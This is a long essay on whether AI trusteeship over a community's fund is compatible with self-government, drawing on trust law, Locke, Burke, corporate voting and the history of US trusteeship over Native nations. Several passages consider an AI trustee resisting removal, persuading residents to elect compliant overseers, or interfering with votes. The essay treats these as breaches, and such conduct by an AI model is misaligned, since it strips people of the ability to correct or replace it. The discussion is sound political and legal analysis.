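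Suppose the hundred adults ask a court to let them end the AI's trusteeship and decide by vote how to spend the fund. The court must consider whether this would benefit each child. If the AI would build the hospital and the voters would build the clinic, each child would lose 20 healthy months from this year's decision alone. A judge who accepted those figures could hardly call the change a benefit. The objection is about a good AI trustee, and this test would make its trusteeship very hard to end, though it would make a careless AI's trusteeship easy to end.

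The adults could try to compensate the children, as the family did in *Goulding*, perhaps by setting aside money each year for the children's medical care. They could also argue that benefit means more than health. In *Re Weston's Settlements* (1969), a father wanted to move his sons' trusts to Jersey, which would have saved a great deal of tax. Lord Denning refused to approve the move, partly because he thought it better for the boys to grow up in England. Another judge might find that growing up in a town that governs itself is worth 20 months of health. But then the adults would get self-rule only if the judge valued it as highly as they did.

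In American law, the Uniform Trust Code lets a representative consent for a child or an unborn person, unless the two have conflicting interests. A mother who wanted the clinic might well have such a conflict if the hospital would do more for her son. A court could appoint someone else to represent him, who would also have to ask whether he was better off with the AI.

The 1958 Act may not apply to the most likely kind of AI trusteeship. It excludes property settled by Act of Parliament, and a government that wanted an AI to manage public money would probably use a statute. A later Parliament could then repeal that statute without the High Court's consent on behalf of the unborn. Parliaments regularly pass laws that bind children and future generations without a court deciding whether each of them will benefit.

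### Majority rule

A charter could follow Parliament's example and let a simple majority of the adults amend or end the trust. A single holdout could not then block the change, and no one would have to consent on the children's behalf.

Trust law uses majorities for some purposes. Section 11 of the 1996 Act weights beneficiaries' wishes about land by the value of their shares, and under the Uniform Trust Code a group of trustees can act by majority. But neither English nor American law has a general rule that lets most of the beneficiaries dispose of everyone's interests, because each beneficiary's share is her own property and the others have no right to vote it away.

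A town's common affairs are different because no resident can withdraw their share. If the town must choose between a clinic and a hospital, someone will be disappointed. Requiring unanimity favours whoever likes the existing arrangement, while majority rule at least gives each adult the same weight. This argument for majority rule rests on political equality, not on trust law.

The defender of AI trusteeship can add majority rule to the trust. But if the residents would keep the final say only because the charter lets them vote, then the added democracy is what makes the trust compatible with self-rule. The charter would also have to specify who votes, how large a majority is necessary, and what a majority may not do to everyone else. The trustee's duties could still be useful, because the children have no votes and a duty of impartiality would require the AI to consider them however the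 adults voted.

### Between a trustee and an agent

Adding these powers to the charter creates a problem for its defenders. The more the residents can instruct the AI, the more it resembles their agent. If they can instruct it on everything, it is their agent and not their trustee. The objection to trusteeship then no longer applies, but only because the trusteeship is gone, along with the independence that let the AI choose the better hospital. If the residents can neither instruct the AI nor get rid of it, the objection applies in full.

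Sitkoff reports that American settlors commonly let beneficiaries replace the trustee, provided the new one is also independent. Settlors impose this condition partly to avoid a finding that the trustee is the beneficiaries' agent.

The most promising middle position is to let an AI manage the fund from day to day as it thinks best, but let the adults dismiss it by vote. Company directors are a better model for this than the trustees of an ordinary family trust. Greenleaf Trust quotes a passage saying that a trust beneficiary, unlike an agent's principal, "cannot fire or vote-out his or her fiduciaries". Jackson argues that if any private fiduciary law can explain the duties of public officials, it is corporate law, because directors act for a large and varied group that can hold them to account through elections as well as in court.

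Suppose the adults hold a vote every January, and this year the sixty dismiss the AI for preferring the hospital and appoint another system. The new trustee has the same terms and the same duty to use its own judgment, so it studies the evidence. If it also concludes that the hospital is better, the sixty still won't get the clinic.

Human office-holders often give way before it comes to this, since they want to keep their jobs. An AI might not, because its designers might make it indifferent to staying in office to reduce the risk that it would resist removal. (Whether people could remove a much more capable AI is a separate problem.) The threat of dismissal would then have little effect on its decisions, and the vote would be useful only for choosing a different kind of trustee. The sixty would need to find a system that weighed the two buildings more as they did. If every available system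 came from one developer, or had learned to reason in much the same way, they might not find one.

So the adults would also need the power to amend the charter each January, which would let them require a clinic whichever AI held the office. A critic could reply that amending the charter is just a slow way of giving instructions, and that the AI has become their agent rather than their trustee.

I think the critic is only partly right. An agent must follow its principal's lawful instructions at any time and on any detail. A trustee whose terms change once a year must follow rules its beneficiaries made in advance, but for the rest of the year it can refuse their instructions. If the sixty wanted the clinic to turn away the families of the forty, they could not just tell the AI to do so in March. They would have to propose the change openly in January, and the charter could require a larger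 majority for it or forbid it. If the beneficiaries voted every week on which patients the clinic should see first, the AI would hardly be a trustee. There is no precise boundary between the two roles, but courts already have to decide whether someone is a trustee or an agent.

An annual vote may also come too late. By January the AI will have spent the 1,000 units on the hospital, and dismissing it will not recover them. This matters little for a budget that renews every year. For decisions that nobody can reverse, the charter would need to make the AI wait until the adults had voted. That would give them a temporary veto over the largest decisions and leave the AI free to make the rest.

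### Helping people decide

In all these arrangements, a trustee decides and the residents have some way to interfere. Disability law has an alternative for when one person understands much less than the people around them. In supported decision-making, that person keeps the legal power to decide, without a guardian, and chooses one or more supporters to help them use it.

A man with an intellectual disability might ask his sister to come with him to see a surgeon. She can explain the operation in words he understands, remind him of what happened last time, help him compare the risks, and make sure the surgeon understands his answer. If he decides against the operation, his decision stands even if she would have chosen to have it. Texas passed a law in 2015 recognising such agreements. It lets the supporter gather and explain information but not make the decision.

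The main international source is Article 12 of the United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006). It requires states to recognise that people with disabilities have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and to give them access to any support they need to use it. Safeguards must respect the person's "rights, will and preferences" and prevent conflicts of interest and undue influence.

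Governments disagree about how far this goes. In 2014 the committee that monitors the convention called on states to replace guardianship with support. When nobody can find out what a person wants, it said, others should act on the best interpretation of the person's will and preferences rather than their own view of the person's best interests. Canada and Australia had declared when they ratified the convention that they understood it to permit substitute decisions in some circumstances. They have a point about someone in a coma, because another person has to make the decision, even when trying to follow the patient's wishes.

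Most adults who would live under an AI trustee are competent, like the man at the surgeon's, even though someone else understands the evidence better. If he may keep the decision with his sister's help, it is hard to see why the residents should lose theirs because a machine understands hospitals better than they do. This is a strong reply to the view that unequal understanding alone justifies a trustee. The AI could explain its forecasts, answer questions, point out which differences between the two buildings matter most to each resident, and then build whatever they voted for.

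A supporter who explains everything can also steer the person it helps, and the AI's skill at persuasion would make this a serious danger. Article 12's safeguards suggest that the residents should choose their own supporters and that nobody with an interest in the outcome should be one. A hundred supporters would not help much if they were all copies of the same system, because they would all give the same opinion. Support also takes time, so the residents could use it to choose between a clinic and a hospital, but not to approve thousands of purchases a day. They would still have to delegate many decisions.

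The greatest difference is that the man at the surgeon's is deciding about his own body, while the sixty would be choosing for everyone. If the man chooses badly, he bears nearly all of the consequences, and most people would accept his right to take the risk. If the sixty still vote for the clinic after the AI has explained the evidence as well as anyone could, the children, who had no vote, will bear part of the consequences.

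## Government as a trust created by the people

Voters cannot give most elected representatives binding orders, but hardly anyone thinks this makes the voters wards. Political writers have described government as a trust for more than three centuries. A defender of AI trusteeship can therefore argue that trusteeship and self-rule have long coexisted, and that an AI would just be a new kind of trustee. The strength of this reply depends on what the people in those older accounts could do about a trustee they no longer wanted.

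### How Locke's trust begins and ends

The English philosopher John Locke gives the best-known account of government as a trust in the *Second Treatise* (1689). Individuals form a society and authorise a legislature to make laws for the public good. The legislature has "only a Fiduciary Power to act for certain ends", and the people may remove or change it if it acts against those ends.

In trust terms, the people are both settlor and beneficiary. Locke also makes them the judge of whether the trustee has broken the trust, because whoever appoints a "Trustee or Deputy" must be able to discard him when he fails. An ordinary settlor can remove a trustee only if the terms of the trust reserve that power, and a court decides whether the trustee has breached the trust. Locke's people are in some ways more like a principal who can revoke an agent's authority. The people set the terms and can replace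 the office-holder or end the arrangement, but they do not give instructions about particular laws.

Legislators break the trust if they seize people's property or make themselves arbitrary masters of people's lives. A ruler breaks it by bribing representatives, or by using promises and threats to decide in advance whom voters will elect, which Locke compares to poisoning a fountain. An AI would also break this kind of trust if it persuaded the residents, without bribes or threats, to elect only overseers who would always agree with it, even if its hospitals were excellent.

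Building one hospital against the wishes of the sixty is a much smaller matter. Locke expects people to put up with great mistakes and "many wrong and inconvenient Laws", and to rise only when a long series of abuses makes a ruler's bad intentions plain. Since the people are the judge, nobody could overrule them if they called the hospital a breach, but Locke would think they were misusing the right. He leaves ordinary disagreements to whatever elections their constitution provides.

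Even the right to remove a government that breaks its trust is hard to use. Locke says the community always keeps this supreme power, but that it "can never take place till the Government be dissolved", which happens when the rulers betray their trust. Until then, the people cannot take back the political power they gave up. If a ruler denies the betrayal and refuses to let the people decide, the people can only "appeal to Heaven", which in practice means fighting.

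Fighting could work against a king, because a king needs soldiers who will obey him. James II lost his throne in 1688 after many of his officers changed sides. An AI that ran the power stations and the police might not depend on anyone's obedience. Locke says it is mockery to tell people they may look after their liberty once they are in chains, and insists that they have a right to prevent tyranny as well as to escape it. On that reasoning, a people should not create a trustee that it could remove only by winning a war.

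Locke's last paragraph describes a peaceful way for the people to recover power. If they gave the legislature its power only for a fixed time, that power returns to them when the time is up, and nobody has to prove a breach of trust. So his account supports the defender of AI trusteeship only if the people keep a way of taking power back that they can use in practice.

### Burke and the voters of Bristol

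In 1774 Bristol elected two members of Parliament who disagreed about what they owed the voters. Henry Cruger favoured letting voters give their representatives binding instructions. Edmund Burke rejected such instructions in his *Speech to the Electors of Bristol* (1774). He said that voters' wishes should carry great weight with him and that he should always put their interests before his own. But he argued that a representative owes voters his judgment as well as his hard work, and "he betrays, instead of serving you, if he sacrifices it to your opinion".

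Burke thought lawmaking was a matter of reasoning, so it was absurd for one group of people to hear the arguments while another, perhaps three hundred miles away, reached the conclusion. He also thought a member of Parliament should serve the interest of the whole nation, even when it conflicted with the interest of the city that had elected him. An AI that preferred the hospital could make much the same argument to the sixty. Burke also claimed that his judgment was "a trust from Providence" and did not come from the voters, and the AI could adapt this by saying that its own judgment came from training.

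Bristol's voters could remove Burke simply because they no longer wanted him, a power the fund's adults lack under the original terms. He had acted against the voters' wishes on several issues, including trade with Ireland, and by 1780 they were so discontented that he had no chance of winning again and withdrew from the contest. He may well have been right about Ireland, and nobody had shown that he was careless or corrupt.

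Burke stayed in Parliament, however, because his patron, Lord Rockingham, gave him a safe seat, which he kept until he retired in 1794. An election removes someone from power only if the voters control every way into it. Suppose the residents dismissed the AI, and its developer then arranged for the next trustee to take all its advice from the same system. The AI would keep its influence, much as Burke kept a place in Parliament after he lost his Bristol seat.

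Political scientists call Burke's model "trustee representation", and Jackson defends it as a democratic arrangement. Most people don't have the time or the wish to study every public question, and voters can't give useful instructions about a new epidemic. A representative with independent judgment can also speak for people who have no vote. Burke spoke in Parliament for Irish Catholics and for Indians living under the East India Company, and the fund's 20 children need someone to speak for them too.

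This is a good reason to want an office-holder who does not simply obey the majority, but a weaker reason to want one whom nobody elects. Jackson describes Burke's long campaign against the East India Company's abuses as fruitless, and the Indians whose cause he took up could not vote out the members who ignored him. Trustee representation in her sense is democratic because voters can hold the representative to account at the next election. Anyone who uses Burke's speech to defend an AI trustee therefore also has to accept that the trustee must be elected, as Burke was in Bristol.

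### A trust that does not need consent

A modern legal theory keeps the idea of government as a trust but does not rely on a founding agreement. Developed mainly by the law professors Evan Criddle and Evan Fox-Decent, it treats the state as a fiduciary for everyone under its power, whether or not they had any part in setting it up. Fox-Decent's book *Sovereignty's Promise* (2011) starts from the fact that people depend on the state and cannot easily avoid doing so. In *Keeping the Promise of Public Fiduciary Theory* (Criddle and Fox-Decent, 2016), the test of legitimacy is whether an official act can be understood as taken "on behalf of every agent subject to the state's power".

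This theory has a clear advantage over Locke's account, because almost nobody alive has consented to their government in any ordinary sense. It also covers foreigners and children. Criddle and Fox-Decent even apply it where consent is plainly missing. They point out that international law treats an army occupying enemy territory as a trustee for the people there, and they also cite the international administrations of Kosovo and East Timor. In other work they draw on Kant's view that parents owe their children care because they brought them into the world without their consent.

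Occupiers and parents are awkward examples to use in arguing that a people under trusteeship still governs itself. Suppose the developer took control of the fund without asking anybody and had the AI run it impartially for all 120 people. Every decision could be understood as taken on behalf of everyone, perhaps more easily than a majority's decision to build the clinic. The test as stated covers how someone uses power, but not how they got it. A defender of the test could add that an occupation is supposed to be temporary, or that a people has a right to choose its own government. Both additions seem right to me, but they would serve the purpose that consent serves in Locke.

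Criddle and Fox-Decent come closest to answering the objection when they argue that a fiduciary may not use power arbitrarily. They say that anyone with fiduciary power must take due account of the beneficiaries' interests and views. Officials must also publish their reasons and let an independent body test them. For instance, a state that restricts a human right usually has to show a court that the restriction is a proportionate way of achieving some public purpose. In *Suresh*, Canada wanted to deport a man who said he would face torture. The Supreme Court ruled in his favour because the government had not disclosed enough of its case for him to answer it.

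These are much stronger duties than Lady Helen Walsh's trustees had. If an AI had to defend its choice of the hospital before an independent body, the residents would have less reason to feel that it treated them as inferiors. But the reviewer would ask only whether the AI's reasons were acceptable, and the extra healthy years are a very good reason. The sixty would lose after a fair hearing, and could not replace the AI afterwards. (The authors also hold that fiduciary duties prevent domination, which depends on who can enforce them.)

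In their article, Criddle and Fox-Decent reject a requirement that would make it harder for an AI to hold such an office. Leib and another critic, Stephen Galoob, think a fiduciary must care about the beneficiary for the right reasons. In their example, a hedge fund that leaves its investment decisions to software could obey every rule about profits and conflicts of interest and still be disloyal. Criddle and Fox-Decent reply that they know of no actual case like this, and that the law governs what fiduciaries do and can justify, not their private motives. If they are right, an AI could be treated as a fiduciary without anyone first finding out whether it really cares about the residents. Under their theory, neither a lack of conscience nor a lack of consent would then be grounds for refusing it the office.

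### When judges enforce the trust

Some American scholars go further and argue that the United States Constitution creates fiduciary duties that courts can enforce. Bray and Miller (2020) argue in *Against Fiduciary Constitutionalism* that this view misreads both the Constitution and the philosophers. They are also suspicious of how politically convenient the view has been. Supporters used it under President Obama to argue that his health-care law was unconstitutional, and others used it under President Trump to argue that he was unlawfully enriching himself.

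According to Bray and Miller, the philosophers were mostly speaking in metaphors. Plato's rulers are "guardians" in English translations, but the Greek word could mean a sentry, and Plato chose it over words more closely linked to legal guardianship. Cicero compared governing to a guardian's office. Locke's trust involves no deed, no transfer of property to a trustee and no court. The people enforce it themselves, through elections or, in extreme cases, rebellion.

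This matters for the claim that trust and self-rule have long gone together. In Locke's account, the people keep control because they enforce the trust themselves, and calling the arrangement a trust adds nothing to that control. A charter that used Locke's vocabulary but had judges enforce it would leave out what made his trust compatible with self-rule. However, Bray and Miller object to a way of reading an old document, and their argument does not rule out writing a new one with duties that courts can enforce.

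Seth Davis's article *The False Promise of Fiduciary Government* (2014), which Jackson cites often, criticises attempts to use fiduciary law to give judges control over political decisions. A duty of undivided loyalty makes no sense for someone who serves people with opposing interests, so courts turn it into a duty of impartiality. But people disagree about what is impartial. Davis also points out that the Constitution already provides impeachment and elections as remedies for officials who betray the public's trust.

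Jackson develops the most complete version of this criticism. Private trust law can work because a known settlor has written down fixed wishes for the benefit of identifiable people. In politics it is hard to say who the settlor is. If it is the founders of the state, the dead govern the living. If it is the people now alive, there is no single set of wishes to carry out, because they disagree with one another, many have no opinion on most questions, and their survey answers change with the wording. Someone else then has to say what the settlor wants and what is good for the beneficiaries.

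A demagogue may claim to speak for the people and treat anyone who disagrees as their enemy. An AI would probably be more believable in this role than any politician, because it could forecast every resident's opinion. Even if every forecast were correct, a hundred residents would still want different things, and the AI would have chosen how to combine their opinions into one answer.

Judges may also take it on themselves to block an elected body's decisions. In the 1950s, an English court stopped Birmingham from giving older people free bus travel because it regarded this as a gift to one group at the other ratepayers' expense. In 1981 the House of Lords held that the Greater London Council had acted unlawfully by cutting bus and Underground fares. The party that controlled the council had won the election after promising the cut in its manifesto. The judges relied on the wording of a transport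 statute as well as on a duty to ratepayers, but Jackson still has good reason to cite both decisions as warnings. If the fund's adults could order a clinic, one of the forty might use a similar argument to get a court to stop it.

These critics all assume that a better check than the courts is available. Judges can leave an elected council alone when it misjudges its bus fares, because the council will face the voters. If nobody can vote an AI trustee out, the same judicial restraint would leave it with no check. Courts can also be useful where elections work. Jackson mentions English officials in the 1830s who used trust law to recover money that their predecessors had disposed of before an election. Replacing those predecessors would not by itself have brought the money back.

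### Voting for directors

In company law, the private model that Jackson prefers, shareholders disagree about what they want. Some hope to sell at a profit next week, others are saving for retirement, and short-sellers want the price to fall. Courts in Delaware, whose law governs many American companies, do not decide which group is right. Under the "business judgment rule," they presume that directors acted honestly and on good information, and they hardly ever overturn a decision merely because it was poor.

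Courts have been much stricter when directors interfere with voting. In *Blasius v. Atlas* (1988), one of Jackson's examples, a shareholder planned to enlarge a company's board and fill the new seats with a majority of its own choice. The directors stopped this by quickly adding two seats and filling them. The judge accepted that they had acted in good faith to protect the company from a plan they thought harmful, but he ruled against them because they had no "compelling justification" for obstructing a vote. He reasoned that directors may well know better than shareholders what is good for the company, but that this is irrelevant to who the directors should be.

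A court could treat an AI trustee in the same way. It would accept the AI's choice between the clinic and the hospital without deciding which was better, but it would closely examine anything the AI did to the electoral roll, the date of the vote or the information that residents received beforehand. The AI could not justify interfering with the vote by showing that it had acted in good faith or had correctly predicted that the residents were about to make a mistake. This works only if the residents have a vote for the court to protect, but it seems better than asking judges to check the AI's medical statistics, which they would probably do badly.

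Company law also needs changes before it can apply to a people. Shareholders usually vote in proportion to their shares, which has the same drawback as weighing beneficiaries' wishes by value. Workers usually have no vote in the company, but they can rely on labour laws that they helped to make as citizens. Jackson points out that people whom a state excludes from its elections have no higher law to protect them, so she wants every citizen to have an equal vote. An AI with the powers of a state would need the same rule for the same reason.

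### Who would create an AI's trust

People can ordinarily put into trust only what they own. The AI's developer owns its computers and its profits, and could put either in trust for everyone's benefit. But it does not own a town's water supply or the power to tax, so it cannot place those in trust with the AI. If the developer wrote the charter for a town's affairs, it would be giving the residents a trustee they had not asked for.

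The developer may have a large influence on the terms even if somebody else writes them. The fund's charter does not say how to weigh a child's healthy years against a ninety-year-old's, so the AI's training would settle that. To be the real settlor, a people would need to write more precise terms and have some way to check how the AI interprets them and to have it retrained.

A national legislature could write the charter as an ordinary statute. Locke would object if the statute gave an AI the power to make laws. In his view the people gave the legislature power to make laws, not to make legislators, so only the people could put an AI in its place. Modern legislatures delegate a great deal to agencies and central banks, and his rule looks too strict where they can take the power back by a simple vote. It looks more sensible where they can't, because a legislature elected for five years would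 then be giving away power that belonged to its successors.

If the AI's decisions affected people in every country, governments might create the trust by treaty. Many of those governments do not answer to their own people, who would be settlors only in name. Giving each state one vote would make Tuvalu, with around 10,000 people, equal to India, with over 1.4 billion. If amendments required every state's consent, a single government could keep the AI in office for the whole world.

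A vote of all humanity would come closest to Locke's founding agreement, but it would still differ. In Locke's account, each person first agrees to join a society, and only then may a majority decide for the rest. Humanity has never formed such a society. If 60% of the world's adults voted for an AI trustee, most people in some countries would have voted against it, and they could reasonably ask why everyone else's votes should bind them. More than two billion children would have had no vote.

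The choice of settlor still matters, since it usually determines who can change the terms later. But none of these candidates could create a trust that everyone had consented to, and nearly every existing state lacks such consent too. Jackson calls the sovereign people a fiction, and thinks a democracy should make it as real as possible by giving every living citizen an equal part in choosing those who govern. By that standard, a flawed founding might become acceptable if the people living under the trust could replace the trustee and rewrite the charter, powers they would need even if the founding vote had been perfect.

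### People born after the vote

At present rates of birth and death, about half the world's adults in thirty years will be people who are now too young to vote or not yet born. If a charter adopted today could never be amended, about half the adults living under it by then would have had no chance to vote on it.

Locke's settlors have the same problem, since he says elsewhere in the *Second Treatise* that a father's agreement cannot bind his son. He answers that people consent tacitly by staying in a country and using its roads. This is not very convincing even for a country, since many people cannot afford to leave, and it would fail completely for an AI with authority over the whole planet, which no one could leave.

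In a 1789 letter to James Madison, Thomas Jefferson made the more drastic proposal that every constitution and law should expire after about 19 years. He had calculated from mortality tables that most of the adults alive at any moment would be dead by then. Madison replied that governments need some stability, and that one generation often takes on debts for improvements that benefit the next. Both points apply to the fund. A hospital may take ten years to build and fifty to pay for, and a new majority that abandoned it halfway would waste most of the money.

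Jackson's less drastic view is that a constitution should remain permanently open to change, because people not yet born will also belong to the people in whose name it governs. Although a charter that is easy to change may offer minorities little protection, protecting the forty from the sixty doesn't require a permanent trustee. The charter can require a larger majority to turn the forty's families away from the clinic and still let a bare majority replace the AI.

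### What would take the place of elections

Jackson mentions that elections let citizens choose their leaders, give those leaders a reason to look after everyone's interests, and let people object to what a government does in their name. A vote on which AI should be trustee could give people a choice if there were real alternatives, and it could always let them object. But it would do little to motivate an AI that did not mind losing office.

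The residents could restore the motive by electing people instead, such as a council of seven, chosen every four years, that writes the AI's terms, can change them at any meeting, and can dismiss it. If the sixty care enough about the clinic, candidates will promise them one. Burke's problem would return, because a councillor might study the evidence and vote for the hospital anyway, but the residents would also have Bristol's remedy of denying that councillor re-election. The AI's position would be much like a government agency's. The main danger, which Locke would recognise as the poisoned fountain, would be a council that approved whatever the AI recommended, especially if candidates relied on the same AI to write their speeches and find their voters.

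They could also set a fixed term, after which the AI's trusteeship ends unless a majority of all the adults renews it. Suppose that after five years 45 of the hundred adults want to end the trusteeship, 35 want to keep it, and 20 don't care enough to vote. If the charter requires 51 votes to remove the AI, it stays. If the charter requires 51 votes to renew the trusteeship, the AI goes. Locke observed that people are very slow to give up forms of government they are used to, even when everyone can see the faults. That reassured critics who feared constant rebellion, but for anyone worried about an AI that nobody gets round to removing, it is a reason to require those who want to keep the AI to win a vote.

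A lapse would also cause problems. If only the AI knew how to run the fund, residents who wanted to remove the AI might vote to renew just to keep the hospital running. For the vote to be a real choice, the charter would have to include money for a few people who could take over the next morning, although they would have little to do in most years.

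## What happened to peoples placed under trusteeship

A vote to end an AI's trusteeship would be a real choice only if the people under it could manage without the AI. The same problem arose when governments held whole peoples in trust, often on the understanding that the trust would last until those peoples could manage alone. The United States has treated Native American nations as its wards or beneficiaries for nearly two hundred years. After the First World War, the League of Nations placed former German and Ottoman territories in a similar trust. These cases are the best available evidence on whether trusteeship over a people leads to self-rule or delays it.

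### How a duty of protection became a power

Before 1871 the United States dealt with Native nations by treaty, and many treaties placed a nation "under the protection" of the United States. Around 1830 Georgia passed laws claiming authority over Cherokee territory, where prospectors had found gold. The Cherokee Nation asked the Supreme Court to stop the state.

In *Cherokee Nation v. Georgia* (1831), the U.S. Supreme Court dismissed the Cherokee Nation's suit against Georgia. Chief Justice John Marshall, in the leading opinion, called the tribes "domestic dependent nations", whose relations to the United States "resemble that of a ward to his guardian". Since they were not foreign states, they could not bring this kind of suit. A guardian is supposed to step in when a neighbour takes the ward's property, but Marshall's comparison helped to explain why the United States' own court would not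 intervene.

A year later, in *Worcester v. Georgia*, the Court ruled that Georgia had no authority in Cherokee territory. Gover (2006), in *An Indian Trust for the Twenty-First Century*, stresses how narrowly Marshall read the promise of protection. In Marshall's reading, a weak nation could accept a strong one's protection and still govern itself.

The federal government forced the Cherokee to leave anyway. Native nations signed removal treaties under duress, and the government held in trust the money it owed them under those treaties. It invested that money in banks, canals and railways that helped settlers move west (Davis, 2023, *Empire and the Political Economy of Fiduciary Law*).

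By the 1880s, war and the loss of their lands had left many Native nations dependent on the government for food. In 1885 Congress gave federal courts power to try certain crimes that one member of a tribe committed against another, whether or not the tribe agreed. The Supreme Court upheld this law in *United States v. Kagama* (1886). The Court reasoned that the tribes' "weakness and helplessness", which it admitted were largely the federal government's doing, gave the government a "duty of protection, and with it the power".

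Ordinarily, the person who creates a trust gives the trustee power, and duties come with that power. In *Kagama*, the Court reasoned from a duty the government had taken on to a power the tribes had never granted. Gover, who once ran the Bureau of Indian Affairs, argues that the trust responsibility became the source of an almost unlimited federal authority, which lawyers call plenary power.

### What happened to the land

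In 1887 Congress passed the General Allotment Act, which divided reservations into plots for individual families. The government would hold each plot in trust for 25 years and open the "surplus" land to settlers. Lawmakers expected the owners to learn to farm for profit during the trust period, and they expected the tribes to disappear.

Lone Wolf, a Kiowa chief, sued to stop the division of the reservation his people shared with the Comanche and Apache. Their treaty required three-quarters of the men to consent before they gave up any land. He said that fewer had agreed, and that officials had obtained many of the signatures by fraud. In *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903), the Supreme Court refused to look into either charge. It held that Congress could override the treaty and judges had to presume Congress had acted in "perfect good faith". It called the sale "a mere change in the form of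 investment".

In *Keech v Sandford*, an English court barred a trustee from keeping a lease for himself, even though the landlord had refused to renew it for the child who was the trust's beneficiary. By contrast, the United States could open the land of a people under its trusteeship to its own settlers, and the owners could not get a court to review whether the deal was fair.

Gover reports that Native land in trust fell from 155.6 million acres in 1881 to 104 million in 1890 and 78 million in 1900. By 1934, when Congress abandoned allotment, 52.1 million acres remained in Native ownership, a third of the 1881 figure. Part of this loss came before the 1887 Act, but settlers acquired 60 million acres under the allotment policy alone.

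A 1906 law let the Department of the Interior release a plot from trust early if it judged the owner "competent". The department sent out "competency commissions" to decide who qualified. Officials presumed that people of wholly Native descent were incompetent and that people with some European ancestry were more likely to be competent. An owner judged competent could sell the land but also had to pay state taxes on it. These owners lost 23 million acres through sales and foreclosures.

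The trust had probably been protecting owners from tax collectors and dishonest buyers, as this last figure suggests, and a defender of trusteeship could cite that. But the same trustee had first broken up the tribes' common land, and it then chose which owners to release by a test that had little to do with managing a farm.

Owners who stayed under the trust did not learn much farming either. Officials found tenants for many of the plots, negotiated the leases, collected the rent and passed it on. Between 1910 and 1930, the area owners farmed themselves fell by more than a quarter. The Meriam Report, a government-commissioned study, found in 1928 that 71% of reservation residents lived in communities with an average income below $200 a year. Poor land and lack of money to invest must also have contributed to these outcomes, but the trust is a clearer case of people losing the chance to practise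 a skill than anything yet known about AI.

In Oklahoma, private guardians did similar damage. Davis recounts how the Dakota writer Zitkala-Ša spent five weeks there in 1923 investigating the county courts. She and two co-authors reported that judges, who faced re-election every two years, were declaring Native landowners incompetent and giving the guardianships to their friends. These guardians took a share of their wards' wealth, as did lawyers, bankers and merchants.

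### Accounts that nobody could reconstruct

When the owner of a plot died without a will, each heir inherited a share, and their heirs divided the shares again. By the time Gover wrote, there were more than 1.65 million shares of 2% or less in about 32,000 plots. The government had to work out how much rent each share had earned and pay it to the right person.

In 1996 Elouise Cobell, a banker and member of the Blackfeet Nation, sued for an accounting on behalf of hundreds of thousands of people with such accounts. The Department of the Interior could not produce one. Many records were missing, and in 2008 the trial judge concluded that the department could not do a proper accounting with the money Congress was willing to spend. The parties settled in 2009 for $3.4 billion. About $1.5 billion was for the account holders, and most of the remaining $1.9 billion was for buying small shares of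 land and returning them to tribal control.

The parties negotiated the $3.4 billion figure, and nobody knows how much the government owed. A beneficiary normally uses the trustee's accounts to prove wrongdoing. Here the accounts were so bad that the account holders could not use them to establish the extent of the wrongdoing, and they needed thirteen years of litigation to get a settlement.

### Ending a trust badly, and changing it

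After the Second World War, Congress decided to end the trust, a policy known as termination. The Bureau of Indian Affairs listed the tribes it considered ready for it. Over about 13 years from 1953, the government withdrew its programmes and protection from more than 100 tribes. About 13,000 people lost their legal status as Indians, and nearly 1.4 million acres lost the protection of the trust. The tribes soon lost most of that land.

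Termination left Native nations with less control over their affairs because it put them under the laws of the surrounding states. Gover thinks this experience explains why tribes have often preferred "even a deeply flawed trust to no trust at all". Termination also shows that a people can be worse off after a trusteeship ends if the trustee chooses the date and keeps no obligations afterwards.

In a 1970 message to Congress, President Richard Nixon rejected both termination and what he called the "suffocating pattern of paternalism". Native people then controlled only 1.5% of the Interior Department's programmes that served them directly. The Indian Self-Determination and Education Assistance Act of 1975 let a tribe take over a federal programme, such as a clinic or a school, and receive the money the agency would have spent on it.

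According to *What the Future Holds* (Washburn, 2017), the change was slow at first, partly because some of the officials negotiating these contracts were negotiating away their own jobs. But by 2015 tribes were running more than half of all federal Indian programmes (Strommer and Osborne, 2015). The number of tribal courts rose from about 117 in 1976 to 234 in a later federal count.

Washburn, who also once headed Indian affairs at the Interior Department, says there is broad agreement that services improved. Tribal officials know local problems better than federal officials do, and they answer to the people who use the services. Running programmes also taught tribal governments many of the skills of government, such as budgeting, controlling spending and going through audits. The earlier trust had mostly prevented tribes from governing themselves and learning these skills. The Act is probably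 not the only cause of their recovery, since more than a third of tribes also have income from casinos.

The 1975 Act kept a test of readiness. Nixon had wanted tribes to be able to take over programmes without the agency's approval, but Congress let the Secretary of the Interior refuse a contract if the service would not be satisfactory. Gover says agencies have almost no discretion to refuse. If so, the main change was that officials now need a reason to refuse a tribe, whereas the competency commissions had required landowners to show that they were fit.

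Reese's *The Three Phases of the Tribal Self-Determination Era* (2025) divides the years since then into three overlapping phases, each less paternalistic than the last. In the first, the government let tribes administer its programmes. In the second, an order that President Bill Clinton signed in 2000 required the government to consult tribes on policies that affected them, but gave them no veto. In the third, under President Joe Biden, the government began to defer to tribes' own priorities. An order of December 2023 directed agencies to attach fewer conditions to tribal funding, and the government made more than 200 agreements to manage federal land and water jointly with tribes.

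President Donald Trump rescinded the 2023 order in March 2025. The tribes had not agreed to this and could not prevent it. Reese thinks the deeper problem is that tribes still rely on federal money, because past policies destroyed their economies and the courts have limited their power to tax. A tribe may run its own clinic and still have to close it if the federal government withdraws the funds. Reese therefore wants the next phase to be a large investment in tribal governments to end this dependence.

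### Whether the trust was remade or given up

Davis, who also criticises the use of fiduciary law in American government generally, thinks a trust is the wrong model for relations with Native nations. According to Bethany Berger's Jotwell review of his *American Colonialism and Constitutional Redemption*, he argues that a settlor typically writes a trust without the beneficiaries' consent, and that the trustee has control because the beneficiaries supposedly cannot manage their own affairs. A relationship built on those assumptions cannot easily support a people's self-determination. Davis would replace the trust with a relationship based on continuing consent and mutual respect, like the diplomacy between Native and European governments in earlier centuries.

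This goes too far as a description of all trusts, since Taylor's brother is able to manage his own affairs. But it is hard to dispute as a description of the government's trust over the tribes, because the government appointed itself trustee and *Kagama* based the government's power on the weakness of the people it governed. Berger agrees with most of the argument but thinks plenary power has other sources in the Constitution. If she is right, Congress would keep its power over the tribes even if everyone stopped calling it a trustee.

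Washburn believes the trust has greatly improved. He says it now obliges the United States to protect tribes' sovereignty, stay out of their internal affairs, consult them before acting, and pay for their governments. In his view, the United States owes tribes these duties because it took their land, and the duties no longer rest on any claim that Native people are incapable.

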